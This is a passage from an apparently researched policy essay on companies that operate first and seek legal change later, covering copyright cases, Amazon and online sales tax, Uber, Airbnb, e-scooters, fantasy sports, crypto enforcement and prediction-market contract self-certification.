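| *Fortnightly* and *Teleprompter* (1968, 1974) | Aerials and cables | The broadcasters | Won, until Congress changed the law |
| *Sony* (1984) | Nothing | The broadcasters | Won |
| *Napster* (2001) | The index of files | Nobody, for most of the copies | Lost |
| *Cablevision* (2008) | The recorders | Cablevision | Won |
| *Aereo* (2014) | Aerials and recorders | The broadcasters | Lost |

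Napster's continuing control over its service counted against it, while Sony benefited from having no control over Betamax recorders after selling them. But Cablevision won even though it ran all its recorders, so control does not explain every result. Control matters most when users are breaking the law, because a company that could stop them but does nothing is helping them. When users are acting lawfully, as most Betamax owners were, attributing the copying to them can be a complete defence.

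Aereo and the early cable companies operated in almost the same way but got opposite rulings, mainly because of the 1976 Act. In 1968 the Supreme Court had to compare cable with broadcasters and viewers, and found it more like a viewer. By 2014 the Court could compare Aereo with cable, which Congress had deliberately brought under copyright law. The cases are few, and *Sony* was decided by one vote, but they suggest that the argument works best for the first company of its kind.

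### The seller with no shop

Online shops got their tax advantage from a mail-order case. Quill, an office-supplies company, sold almost $1 million of goods a year in North Dakota but had no shops or staff there, and the state wanted it to collect tax on those sales. In *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992) the Supreme Court held that a state could require this only of a seller with a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Without such a rule, mail-order companies might have to follow the requirements of more than 6,000 tax authorities. The rule dated from 1967, and the Court conceded that it might have decided differently if the question were new. It kept the rule because an industry had grown up relying on it and Congress was free to change it.

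Buyers still owed the tax and were supposed to declare it, but hardly any did. *Can Taxes Shape an Industry* (Baugh, Ben-David and Park, 2014) cites research finding that only 0.3 per cent of households in California and New Jersey reported any such tax, and even in Maine only 9.8 per cent did. In practice, an online shop could undercut a local one by the full amount of the sales tax, which reached 10 per cent in some places. Jeff Bezos based Amazon in Washington partly because the state was small, so few of the company's customers would be charged the tax.

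Congress left the rule unchanged for 26 years, even though state governments and retail chains were losing money and lobbied hard against it. That is hard to reconcile with Crootof and Ard's explanation for delay, which is that the people harmed are too scattered to organise. Supporters estimated that collecting the tax could bring in $23 billion, according to the public radio station WGCU (2014). The Senate passed the Marketplace Fairness Act in 2013 by 69 votes to 27, but the House never voted on it, and a 2015 version also failed. Opponents could call the bill a tax rise, although buyers already owed the money. eBay and small online sellers objected to the cost of complying, and members from states with no sales tax had little to gain. Opponents could defeat the bill by blocking it in either chamber.

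The states tried to broaden the definition of physical presence instead. In 2008 New York passed a law that counted Amazon's affiliates, the website owners who earned a commission for sending it customers, as a physical presence. Amazon challenged the law in court and lost, but collected the tax in New York while the case went on. In several other states, Amazon and its rival Overstock dropped their affiliates to avoid collecting the tax.

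Amazon began to change its position in 2011. It wanted warehouses near its customers so that it could deliver faster, and a warehouse was a physical presence under any definition. Since it would have to collect the tax anyway, it bargained over when to start. In California it gave up a campaign to repeal the state's new law by referendum in return for a year's delay. In Texas, which had billed it $269 million in back taxes, it settled and promised to create jobs. Amazon also endorsed a federal bill that would have made its online rivals collect too. By April 2017 it was collecting in every state with a statewide sales tax, though mostly not for the independent sellers on its site.

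### What shoppers did when the tax arrived

Amazon began collecting sales tax on different dates in different states, so economists could measure how much the exemption had been worth. Baugh and colleagues used bank and card records from January 2011 to May 2015, supplied by a service that shows households all their accounts in one place. They studied 275,437 households that had spent more than $200 at Amazon in 2011. About 180,000 of these lived in the 19 states where Amazon began collecting the tax between July 2012 and February 2015. They compared the change in those households' spending with the change over the same months in states where the tax treatment stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences that affect both groups, such as Christmas or Amazon's general growth.

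Households in the 19 states had been spending an average of $39.00 a month at Amazon. Once collection began, they spent $3.65, or 9.4 per cent, less than the comparison predicted, excluding the tax. The average tax rate was 7.5 per cent, so a 1 per cent price rise cut sales by about 1.2 per cent. Spending rose slightly in the three months before the tax because some people bought early, but the later fall lasted.

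The tax reduced spending far more on expensive goods. Spending fell by 5 per cent on purchases under $100, 29 per cent on those of $250 or more, and 51 per cent on those of $700 or more. Many people who wouldn't search other shops to save a dollar of tax will do so to save $70. Purchases of $250 or more had made up a fifth of Amazon spending but accounted for about three-fifths of the loss.

Local shops had hoped to win these customers back, but there is little sign that they did. Best Buy, an electronics chain that already charged tax in most states, had no measurable gain. Newegg, an online electronics shop that still charged no tax in most states, gained 13 per cent, though this was only 25 cents a month per household. Blattman's *The "Amazon Tax"* quoted an early abstract that reported gains of 2.0 per cent for local shops and 19.8 per cent for competitors' online stores, but the main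 text of the 2018 revision does not repeat those figures. The main estimate also changed between drafts, from 11 per cent in *The 'Amazon Tax'* (2014) to 8 per cent in the October 2015 version.

The 9.4 per cent figure is approximate for other reasons too. The households were younger and more urban than average, and all were already Amazon customers. States also chose when to act, and a state in a slump might both need the revenue and have residents who were cutting back. A check for this found no significant difference in economic growth or household income. Giving less weight to large purchases produced a weaker response, with sales falling by 0.83 per cent for each 1 per cent added to the price.

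Einav, Knoepfle and colleagues (2014), in *Sales Taxes and Internet Commerce*, studied eBay shoppers in 2010. Shoppers learned where a seller was, and so whether tax applied, only after clicking on an item. This allowed the researchers to compare people who had shown the same interest in an item but faced different taxes. Shoppers who found an unexpected tax were less likely to buy, and their later purchases shifted towards sellers in other states. Baugh and colleagues report the study's estimate as a 1.7 per cent fall in purchases for each 1 per cent of tax, while the estimate in the 2012 working paper was about 2 per cent. One likely reason for the stronger response is that eBay shoppers could find an untaxed seller on the same site.

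Einav and colleagues also found that when a state's sales tax rose by one percentage point, its residents bought almost 2 per cent more online overall, but 3 to 4 per cent less from online sellers in their own state. In an article for the London School of Economics, LSE (2014), they suggested that taxing all online purchases might reduce them by 8 to 9 per cent in a state with a typical rate, though they acknowledged that this extrapolated beyond their data. Their estimate is still more relevant to a nationwide rule than that of Baugh and colleagues, who measured what happened when Amazon lost its exemption and many rivals kept theirs.

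Together the studies suggest that by the 2010s the gap accounted for roughly a tenth of sales, and much more for expensive goods. Amazon would have made most of its sales even if it had charged the tax, which helps explain why it was willing to trade the exemption for faster delivery. But the Amazon data begin 16 years after the company opened, so they can't be used to determine how many customers first chose it because it was cheaper than a shop that charged tax.

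By then some states wanted to challenge *Quill* directly. In 2016 South Dakota passed a law that applied to any seller with more than $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions a year in the state, and it sued Wayfair, Overstock and Newegg under it. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018) the Supreme Court overruled *Quill* by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that judges had created a tax shelter for businesses that sold to a state's residents while staying out of the state. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that the old rule was wrong, but he thought the Court should leave any change to Congress because online commerce had developed under that rule.

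New York's 2008 law came almost 13 years after Amazon's first sale, and *Wayfair* almost 23 years after. Other states soon copied South Dakota and also made marketplaces such as Amazon collect the tax for the independent sellers they host. By 2023 every state with a statewide sales tax required out-of-state sellers to collect it.

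## Ride-hailing and home rental, 2008 to 2026

Amazon could sell books legally whether or not it collected sales tax. Uber and Airbnb took a bigger legal risk, because many cities had laws that, on a plain reading, banned the rides and short stays they sold. Both companies needed governments to change those laws or stop enforcing them. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) distinguishes this strategy from ordinary corporate lobbying. Carmakers have lobbied against fuel-efficiency rules for decades, but they did not start out planning to overturn a ban on their product. Tesla's strategy was closer to Uber's and Airbnb's, because it intended from the beginning to sell cars directly to drivers, which many states forbade manufacturers to do.

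### Growing too big to ban

A regulatory entrepreneur usually opens for business without asking permission. If officials object, the company can reply that their rules predate its technology and so cannot have been meant to cover it. The argument may be wrong, but regulators can take months or years to establish that, and the company uses the time to grow.

Growth brings political protection as well as revenue, so a company may be willing to lose money to grow. Uber usually kept about 20 per cent of each fare. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, it once cut fares by 25 per cent but paid drivers their share of the old fare. A passenger would pay $15 for a ride that had cost $20, and the driver would still receive $16. Uber would lose a dollar but gain a customer who would complain if a politician tried to take the service away.

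When officials act against the company, it asks its users to pressure them. In 2014 Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating. Uber sent its customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him within days. It also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers, and several weeks later the state gave Uber and its rival Lyft temporary permits.

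Barry and Pollman argue that this works best for a company that can add users cheaply and contact them often. Knowing where users live helps the company direct each complaint to the right councillor. The company also benefits from having both rich and poor users. Political scientists have found that American policy is more likely to change when high earners want it to, but a driver struggling with a mortgage is more persuasive in a television advertisement.

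The type of penalty also affects whether companies will test a law, because investors can pay a company's fines but can't keep its executives out of prison. In Miami-Dade County, Uber and Lyft paid about $4 million in fines before the county legalised them in 2016. Uber alone had more than 10,000 drivers there, so the fines came to less than $400 a driver. In some states, by contrast, running a money-transfer business without a licence is a felony that can lead to prison, and Barry and Pollman report that this made mobile-payment companies less willing to test the licensing rules.

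State and local laws are easier for companies to change than national ones. Campaigns cost less, councils can act faster, and a company that loses in one city can try another. When Portland, Oregon, resisted Uber in 2014, the company started up across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in Portland's suburbs. National laws also tend to bring companies before federal judges, who are not elected. Napster and Aereo had many users, but this did not help them in court. Federal Express was a rare success at the national level. It began lobbying hard for air cargo deregulation in 1976 and won the following year, but only after its largest competitor changed sides and with the support of the head of its regulator.

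*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (Kang 2024) adds that popularity protects a company only from elected governments. It does not deter a competitor with the right to sue. Record companies had that right against Napster, but American taxi companies mostly lacked it against Uber. *Spontaneous Deregulation* (Edelman and Geradin 2016) reports that more than a dozen taxi associations, fleet owners and operators sued, and that courts dismissed almost all the cases on procedural grounds, often because only a regulator could enforce the rules.

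These conditions fit the cases well, partly because Barry and Pollman derived them from those cases. A company that regulators shut down in its first month rarely becomes well known enough to study, so the strategy's success rate is unknown.

### Uber in California

Uber, then called UberCab, opened in San Francisco in 2010 with an app that summoned licensed limousine drivers during their idle hours. Limousine customers normally had to book ahead, while taxis could pick people up on the spot. The app blurred this distinction by bringing a limousine within minutes. In October 2010 the city's transport agency and the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), ordered UberCab to stop. The company refused, and Techdirt's *Company Making Cab/Limo Rides More Efficient Ordered To Stop* (2010) pointed out that the order brought it free publicity.

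In 2012 two of Uber's rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, went further by letting people without a commercial licence carry passengers in their own cars. Uber lobbied local governments to prosecute them, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". Uber then started a similar service, UberX, and argued that the rules did not cover it.

The commission fined all three companies $20,000 each in November 2012, accusing them of operating without proof of insurance and failing to enrol drivers in drug testing, among other violations (CPUC, 2012). A month later it began work on new rules, and in January 2013 it suspended the fines and agreed to let the companies operate in the meantime. In June, Los Angeles ordered them to stop and threatened to arrest their drivers. About 300 taxi drivers circled City Hall, honking at what they called "high-tech bandit cabs".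 The companies replied that they had the state's permission and kept operating, and the city backed down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposal would let ride-sharing firms operate in California* (2013).

On 19 September 2013 the commission created the transportation network company, a legal category for businesses that use an app to connect passengers with people driving their own cars. It wrote 28 rules for these companies (CPUC 2013). Each had to get a state licence, run criminal background checks on its drivers, train them, have their cars pass a 19-point inspection, and carry at least $1 million of insurance per incident, more than limousine companies needed. The commission did not limit the number of cars or set fares. Cities still set taxi fares, and the head of Los Angeles Yellow Cab complained that the new companies were undercutting him with essentially the same service.

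California finished writing these rules about three years after UberCab's launch and less than two years after the first rides in private cars. The commission also held that the companies had been passenger carriers under its authority all along, but by then they had established themselves and obtained rules they could accept. They did not always follow those rules. In January 2016, CPUC's *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016) fined an Uber subsidiary $7.6 million for violating the 2013 decision by withholding data about its rides.

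### City halls and statehouses

In the summer of 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car and led users to a petition. It offered free rides to a protest at City Hall, and its supporters sent the city more than 20,000 emails in five days. Television advertisements featured drivers who said Uber had rescued them from unemployment, and publicized the taxi industry's donations to de Blasio's campaign. The city dropped the plan in July.

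In August 2018, three years after an earlier attempt at a cap had failed, the New York city council froze most new ride-hailing licences for a year and ordered the taxi commission to set minimum pay for drivers. A New York taxi needed a medallion, a transferable permit in limited supply, and the price of one had fallen from more than $1 million in 2013 to less than $200,000 by 2016. Many drivers had borrowed to buy one. Uber was by then too popular to ban, but its reputation had suffered, partly because the press revealed that it had used a tool called Greyball to hide its cars from officials who were trying to catch its drivers.

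Austin, Texas, beat Uber and Lyft sooner. The city wanted drivers' fingerprints checked, and in May 2016 its voters backed it by 56 to 44 per cent despite the companies' heavy advertising. Both companies left. Kang explains that few residents depended on them, since three-quarters commuted by car, and that smaller ride-hailing companies willing to follow the rules soon replaced them. But in 2017 the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rules with a statewide law, and Uber and Lyft returned.

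Other legislatures did the same, and by 2018 most states had limited or removed their cities' power over ride-hailing. This is called preemption, where a higher government's law displaces a lower one's. With preemption, the companies did not have to win in every city and could overturn a local defeat by lobbying a few dozen state legislators.

Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, studied Uber across American cities, state legislatures and courts. They found that Uber successfully disregarded the taxi rules, and that governments then wrote separate, more favourable rules for it instead of deregulating taxis. Standard theories of regulation did not predict this pattern. Collier and colleagues call it "challenger capture", because the newcomer captured the regulator, whereas critics of regulation often warn of capture by an established industry.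 Uber generally accepted rules on safety but resisted limits on prices or the number of cars.

Customers and drivers were too scattered to organise by themselves. Uber mobilised both groups when their interests matched its own. Drivers' interests differed from Uber's on pay and employment rights, so drivers had to rely mainly on lawyers who sued on their behalf. By 2018, those lawsuits had not succeeded.

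In 2018 California's Supreme Court made it much harder for companies to treat their workers as independent contractors, and a 2019 state law extended the ruling. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure that kept their drivers as contractors but guaranteed them minimum pay for time spent on trips. The companies spent about $200 million on the campaign, then a state record, and won about 59 per cent of the vote in November 2020. The state's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024. In 2025 California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise from 2026 while remaining contractors. Crypto companies later spent a similar amount to influence elections to Congress.

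### A transport company after all

Uber had less success in Europe, where national law often governed taxis. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen 2018) contrasts the American response with those of Germany and Sweden. In France, Uber kept running UberPop, a service that used unlicensed drivers, after a new law made it illegal, and paid the drivers' fines. In June 2015 French police detained two Uber executives, and within a week the company suspended the service. Taxi drivers had also just blockaded roads and airports, so the arrests may not have been the only reason, but the timing fits Barry and Pollman's view that personal criminal liability restrains companies more than fines do.

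The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Uber's main legal argument in December 2017. A taxi drivers' association in Barcelona had sued Uber for unfair competition, and the Spanish judge asked the Court whether Uber was a transport business or an online intermediary, since EU law protects intermediaries from many national licensing rules. Uber argued that it only connected drivers with passengers. This argument again attributed the regulated act to the user, in this case the driver.

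The court rejected it because Uber had decisive influence over the rides. Its app brought amateur drivers into a market they would not otherwise have entered. Uber also set the maximum fare, collected the money and had some control over the quality of the cars and the conduct of the drivers. It was therefore providing a transport service, and each member state could require the usual licences. Two years later the same court ruled that Airbnb was an intermediary, because hosts set their own prices and had other ways to find guests.

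European courts and lawmakers also treated employment status differently. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday. A 2024 EU directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to introduce a legal presumption that people working through platforms like Uber are employees when the platform directs and controls them.

### Airbnb and the hidden hotel

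Airbnb launched its website in 2008, offering travellers air mattresses and spare rooms. Landlords soon realised they could earn more from tourists than from tenants, and some turned whole apartments into unlicensed hotels. New York State responded in 2010 by banning most rentals of entire apartments for less than 30 days in buildings with three or more homes. The law had little effect because listings did not show exact addresses, and an inspector outside a large building could not tell which apartments had paying guests.

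San Francisco took a milder approach. In October 2014 it legalised short rentals by residents who registered with the city, but few hosts registered. Proposition F, on the ballot in November 2015, would have tightened the limits. Airbnb spent $8.4 million to defeat it, and more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors. Television advertisements against the measure ran for over 120 times as many minutes as those in favour. They showed people who rented out rooms to pay for childcare or support elderly parents, while the measure's supporters portrayed the beneficiaries of short rentals as rich commercial landlords. Voters rejected the measure by ten percentage points, and Airbnb announced plans for clubs of hosts and guests in 100 American cities to fight similar rules.

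The victory didn't last. In 2016 San Francisco required rental websites to check that their hosts had registered. Airbnb sued, then settled in 2017. When it removed unregistered hosts in January 2018, its listings in the city roughly halved.

New York adopted the same method in Local Law 18, passed in 2022. Hosts must register with the city, and Airbnb may not process bookings for unregistered hosts. For stays of less than 30 days, the host must normally be at home and may have no more than two guests. Airbnb lost a lawsuit against the law in August 2023, and the city began enforcing it on 5 September. Short-term listings fell from about 22,000 in August to just over 3,000 in October, according to Inside Airbnb, a project that tracks the site. Some hosts switched to stays of 30 days or more, which the law does not restrict, so not all of those homes went back to long-term tenants. New York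 passed its first rule within two years of Airbnb's launch, but it was 15 years after the launch before the city enforced one that changed what most hosts did.

The effect on rents is much harder to see. One study, cited in Hughes's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, estimated that Airbnb may have cancelled out half to three-quarters of a year's new housing in New York by 2016. But rents did not visibly drop after September 2023, and Airbnb has used this to argue that the law failed. A large drop was unlikely, however, because the effect of listings on rents appears to be small. A study by Kyle Barron and colleagues, cited by Kang, estimated that a 1 per cent increase in Airbnb listings raised rents by about 0.018 per cent. If the relationship also held in reverse, and for a change this large, New York's 86 per cent fall in listings would lower rents by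 between 1.5 and 3.5 per cent, which ordinary changes in the housing market could easily hide.

Airbnb has since pressed the city council to relax the rules for one- and two-family houses. Governments elsewhere have copied the idea of enforcing rental rules through the website. An EU regulation adopted in 2024 requires platforms, from 20 May 2026, to display hosts' registration numbers, where a local scheme requires them, and to send authorities regular data on bookings.

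### Scooters on the pavement

Bird and Lime tried the strategy with shared electric scooters, under less favourable conditions. They left the scooters on pavements for anyone to unlock with an app. Within about a year they had expanded to 125 cities, and customers had taken more than 10 million rides. But the scooters blocked the way for pedestrians, including people who had never used one. In Los Angeles, some residents set scooters on fire or threw them into the sea.

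San Francisco closed its legal gap on scooters within weeks. Three companies put out scooters without permits in March 2018, and in April the city's supervisors passed a law requiring permits. The companies had to remove their scooters by early June. In August the city gave its first permits to two other companies, Scoot and Skip, which had waited for permission to launch. That summer Bird and Lime switched off their scooters in Santa Monica for a day and urged riders to protest at City Hall, as Uber might have done, but they did not persuade the council.

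Kang attributes the difference to public opinion. Scooters did not replace an unpopular service such as taxis, and the companies had no large workforce of drivers to speak for them. A simpler explanation is that the scooters' visibility, which angered voters, also made the law easier to enforce. City workers could pick up a scooter and impound it, but they had to catch an Uber driver in the act and could not see an Airbnb guest at all.

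### Is it wrong to break the law in order to change it?

Hughes, a philosopher, argues that regulatory entrepreneurship is presumptively unethical in a democracy. Every business expects other people to respect its property, and much of that property, such as shares and money in the bank, exists only because of the law. Business regulations belong to the same system, because they set the terms on which companies may use their property to compete. A hotel owner who obeys the fire code and pays for a licence is entitled to compete with others who do the same. A company that ignores such rules but expects the police to protect its offices is demanding respect for its own legal rights while disregarding those of others.

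Hughes limits the duty to obey with three conditions, so that the argument does not condemn people who defied racial segregation. The duty applies only if the company relies on substantial property rights, reasonable people can defend the disputed rule in good faith, and the company can argue for change through a political process. Segregation laws fail the second condition, but rules on short-term rentals meet it because people can reasonably disagree about how to weigh rents and noise against tourism. If the city cannot catch violators, a tenth of landlords can defeat such a rule by ignoring it, even if nine-tenths of the population want it.

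Democracies are often less open than the third condition suggests. Hughes tests his argument on Philadelphia, where the taxi regulator had a reputation for political patronage and apparently listened mainly to medallion owners. Uber operated there illegally from 2014 to 2016. Hughes accepts that Uber may have been entitled to start, because the law was unclear, but thinks it should have stopped when a court ruled against it in 2015 and taken its case to the state legislature, which legalised the service in 2016.

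One objection is that legislators listened only because Uber already had so many customers. Hughes replies that Uber was not powerless in 2014, since it had just hired David Plouffe, who managed Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. Breaking the law can also make officials unwilling to listen to a company. Dutch officials, for example, refused to discuss new taxi rules with Uber while it was still running UberPop illegally.

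Kang is more sympathetic to Uber, although he does not think it acted out of public spirit. Cities had limited taxi numbers since the 1930s, originally to stop desperate drivers from undercutting one another. By the 2010s those limits mainly protected medallion owners, and few voters knew or cared. If Uber had waited for permission, voters would never have tried its service, and regulators could have refused without anyone noticing. By operating first, Uber let people try the service and forced politicians to find out what voters thought of it. Kang compares the result to a referendum, which a company can lose, as the scooter companies did.

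However, a referendum should count everyone the decision affects, and a company mobilises only its users. Edelman and Geradin note that many disabled people could not use Uber or Lyft, which, unlike most American taxi fleets, did not have to guarantee wheelchair access. Other road users were not mobilised either, though a study that Hughes cites found that ride-hailing was the biggest contributor to growing congestion in San Francisco between 2010 and 2016. Austin is an even harder case for Kang, because its citizens had tried the service and voted in a real referendum, and the state legislature overruled them within about a year.

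## Fantasy sports, crypto tokens and prediction markets, 2006 to 2026

Companies that sell bets or investments have more control over how the law classifies their products than Uber did, because Uber was selling rides whatever it called itself. The law classifies bets and investments largely by their terms, and the companies write those terms. An American football fan who expects Kansas City to win on Sunday can bet on the team with a bookmaker, pick its quarterback in a fantasy contest, or buy a contract that pays $1 if the team wins. The fan risks money on the same game each time. But the bookmaker needs a state gambling licence, many states treat the fantasy contest as a game of skill, and the company selling the contract argues that only a federal financial regulator has authority over it.

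### A fantasy season in one evening

In 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which forbids gambling businesses from accepting online payments for illegal bets. The Act exempts fantasy sports, in which contestants pick teams of real athletes and score points based on the athletes' statistics. To qualify, a contest must fix its prizes in advance, reward knowledge and skill, and draw on more than one real game. Most fantasy leagues at the time lasted a whole season.

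FanDuel opened in 2009 and DraftKings in 2012, and both met those conditions with contests that lasted a day or a weekend. A customer could pay $25 on Sunday morning, lose by the evening and enter again on Monday. Jim Leach, a former congressman who had sponsored the Act, said in 2015 that nobody had imagined one-day contests. The exemption applied only to the federal Act and did not change state gambling laws. Barry and Pollman list DraftKings with Uber among the companies whose plans depended on changing the law.

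The research firm Eilers expected daily contests to collect about $2.6 billion in entry fees in 2015. That November New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, ordered both companies to stop taking bets in the state, which had more daily fantasy players than any other. New York law defines gambling to include staking money on a future event outside one's control, and Schneiderman argued that contestants had no control over how athletes played. The companies replied that choosing the athletes took skill. A judge ordered them to stop in December, but an appeals court let them continue while they appealed. In March 2016 the companies agreed to leave New York while the legislature considered the question, and in August the state legalised and taxed the contests. New York's highest court upheld the law in 2022 by four votes to three.

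Virginia passed the first state licensing law for fantasy sports contests in March 2016, almost seven years after FanDuel opened, and about 20 states had legalised them by the end of 2018. That year the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept most states from allowing sports betting. FanDuel and DraftKings already had millions of customers who staked money on sport, and they became the two largest online bookmakers in the country. The New York attorney general's office calculated from DraftKings' records that 89 per cent of the company's players lost money overall in 2013 and 2014, although DraftKings' advertising suggested that ordinary fans could easily win. FanDuel and DraftKings each paid $6 million to settle New York's claims of false advertising.

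### When a token is a security

Crypto companies wanted to keep their products from being classed as securities. A company that sells securities, such as shares or bonds, to the American public must normally register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish audited accounts. A crypto token is an entry in a shared digital ledger that people can hold and trade. Many companies sold tokens to raise money, much as they might have sold shares, but described them as a way to pay for software they had not yet built.

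The test for whether such a sale involves a security comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about a Florida citrus grove. The Howey company sold strips of the grove, often to guests at a nearby hotel, and offered to tend the trees, sell the fruit and pass on the profits. Howey said it was selling land, but the buyers had no intention of growing oranges themselves. The Court held that Howey was selling investment contracts, which are a type of security. An investment contract exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

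The SEC explained how it would apply the test to tokens in a July 2017 report on The DAO, an investment fund that ran on software. In spring 2016, The DAO had sold tokens for about $150 million worth of ether, a cryptocurrency. Token holders would share any profits and vote on which projects to fund. Before the fund had backed any projects, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and took about a third of the ether.

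The SEC found that buyers had put something of value into a shared fund and hoped to profit. The holders' votes made it harder to decide whether those profits would come from other people's efforts. The SEC concluded that they would, because holders could vote only on proposals that a few appointed curators had approved, and thousands of holders using pseudonyms could not easily act together. The SEC punished nobody but warned other sellers that securities law might apply to them too.

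### Lawsuits instead of rules

The SEC published its DAO report four years after the first public token sale. It did not follow the report with rules written for tokens, and relied mainly on lawsuits until 2025. A company's losses depended partly on how far its sale had gone when the SEC sued.

Block.one raised about $4 billion from a token sale that ended in June 2018. In September 2019 it settled with the SEC for $24 million, or 0.6 per cent of the proceeds. Telegram, a messaging company, had raised $1.7 billion but had not yet delivered its tokens when the SEC sued in October 2019. A judge blocked delivery, and Telegram had to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty.

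Ripple had sold its XRP token for about seven years before the SEC sued it in December 2020. In July 2023 a federal judge, Analisa Torres, held that Ripple had broken the law when it sold XRP directly to hedge funds and other institutions, but not when it sold through exchanges. She reasoned that people who bought on an exchange could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another trader, so they had less reason to expect profits from Ripple's work. The ruling gave professional investors more protection than amateurs, and another judge in the same court rejected its reasoning within weeks. The SEC asked for almost $2 billion, but Ripple's penalty was $125 million.

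The companies complained that there were no written rules for them to follow. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, replied that existing law was clear. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, petitioned the SEC for new rules in 2022, and the SEC refused. In January 2025 an appeals court held that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal.

| Company | Main accusation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
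| Coinbase | Running an unregistered securities exchange | The SEC sued in 2023 and dropped the case in 2025 |
| Ripple | Selling unregistered securities | $125 million penalty |
| Binance | Failing to prevent money laundering | $4.3 billion in penalties; its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison and later received a presidential pardon |
| FTX | Taking customers' deposits | Bankruptcy in 2022; its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, received a 25-year prison sentence |
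| Terraform Labs | Deceiving buyers about a token meant to stay at $1 | Collapse in 2022; its founder, Do Kwon, received a 15-year prison sentence |

Coinbase and Ripple survived because their disputes were about registration, where the law was open to argument. Fraud and money laundering were crimes long before crypto tokens existed, so the uncertainty over securities law did not help the founders who went to prison.

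When the crypto exchange FTX failed, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. The outcomes at two subsidiaries suggest that stricter rules could have protected some of it. Japan required crypto exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, and FTX's Japanese customers could withdraw their money about three months after the collapse. LedgerX, an American subsidiary with a federal derivatives licence, also kept its customers' money intact. Customers of the main exchange waited more than two years for their first payments. Most eventually recovered the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy, but they missed a large rise in crypto prices.

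### Fairshake and the laws it wanted

Crypto companies relied more on money than Uber, which had won political battles by getting customers to write to officials. Coinbase, Ripple and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were the main donors to Fairshake, a political committee that, with two affiliates, raised more than $200 million for the 2024 congressional elections. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Both candidates lost. The advertisements rarely mentioned crypto, but other politicians could see that opposing the industry might hurt them in an election.

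Donald Trump won the presidency in the same election after promising to remove Gensler. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025 and its case against Binance in May. Fairshake had stayed out of the presidential race, and the officials who dropped the cases worked under Trump's appointees, so the committee deserves little direct credit for those decisions. It more likely influenced the GENIUS Act, which passed Congress with bipartisan support and was signed by Trump on 18 July 2025.

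The GENIUS Act covers stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a constant value, usually $1. An issuer must hold a dollar in cash or safe short-term assets for every dollar of stablecoins, and publish the contents of its reserves each month. It may not pay interest to holders. In return, the Act keeps these stablecoins outside the definition of a security. It was the first federal law for stablecoins, and came about 11 years after the largest one, Tether, launched in 2014. New York State had licensed crypto businesses since 2015. The Act is due to take effect by 18 January 2027.

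Most other tokens still have no such law. The House passed a broader bill, the Clarity Act, in July 2025. It would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and other derivatives, according to a summary on the legislation-tracking site Amendment, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. A token could move from the SEC to the CFTC once its network qualified as "mature". On 15 September 2026, the bill got 49 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to advance. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, as CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* reports.

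Democrats then won control of the next Senate. *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026) describes an industry study that rated the bill's passage before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 as possible but unlikely. Fairshake had started 2026 with more than $190 million, but money alone was not enough to pass the bill.

### How an exchange approves its own contracts

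A prediction market sells event contracts, which typically pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract on rain in Chicago trades at 62 cents, traders collectively put the chance of rain at about 62 per cent. They set the price by trading with one another, whereas a bookmaker sets its own odds. Kalshi, a New York company, sells these contracts as derivatives under the Commodity Exchange Act.

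Until 2000 that Act imposed an authorisation default. An exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new futures contract, and had to show that the contract would not be contrary to the public interest. Congress then introduced self-certification, in which an exchange declares that its own contract meets the law and may list it unless the regulator objects. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule, describes how this works:

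1. A company applies for a licence as a designated contract market, the type of exchange that may sell derivatives to the general public. The CFTC reviewed Kalshi's application for nine months before approving it in 2020.
2. The exchange writes a contract and certifies that it complies with the Act and the CFTC's regulations.
3. The CFTC must receive the certification at least one business day before trading starts. An exchange can therefore file on Monday and open trading on Tuesday.
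4. If the CFTC thinks the certification is false, or wants to change the contract's terms, it can suspend the listing while it pursues the matter.
5. The CFTC can also ban an event contract under a special rule that Congress added in 2010. The contract must involve illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar, and the CFTC must find it contrary to the public interest.

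The company goes through the slow part only once, when it gets its licence. After that, the CFTC has to find any problems and make the case against each contract it objects to. By June 2026 it had used the special rule only twice, both times against contracts on politics.

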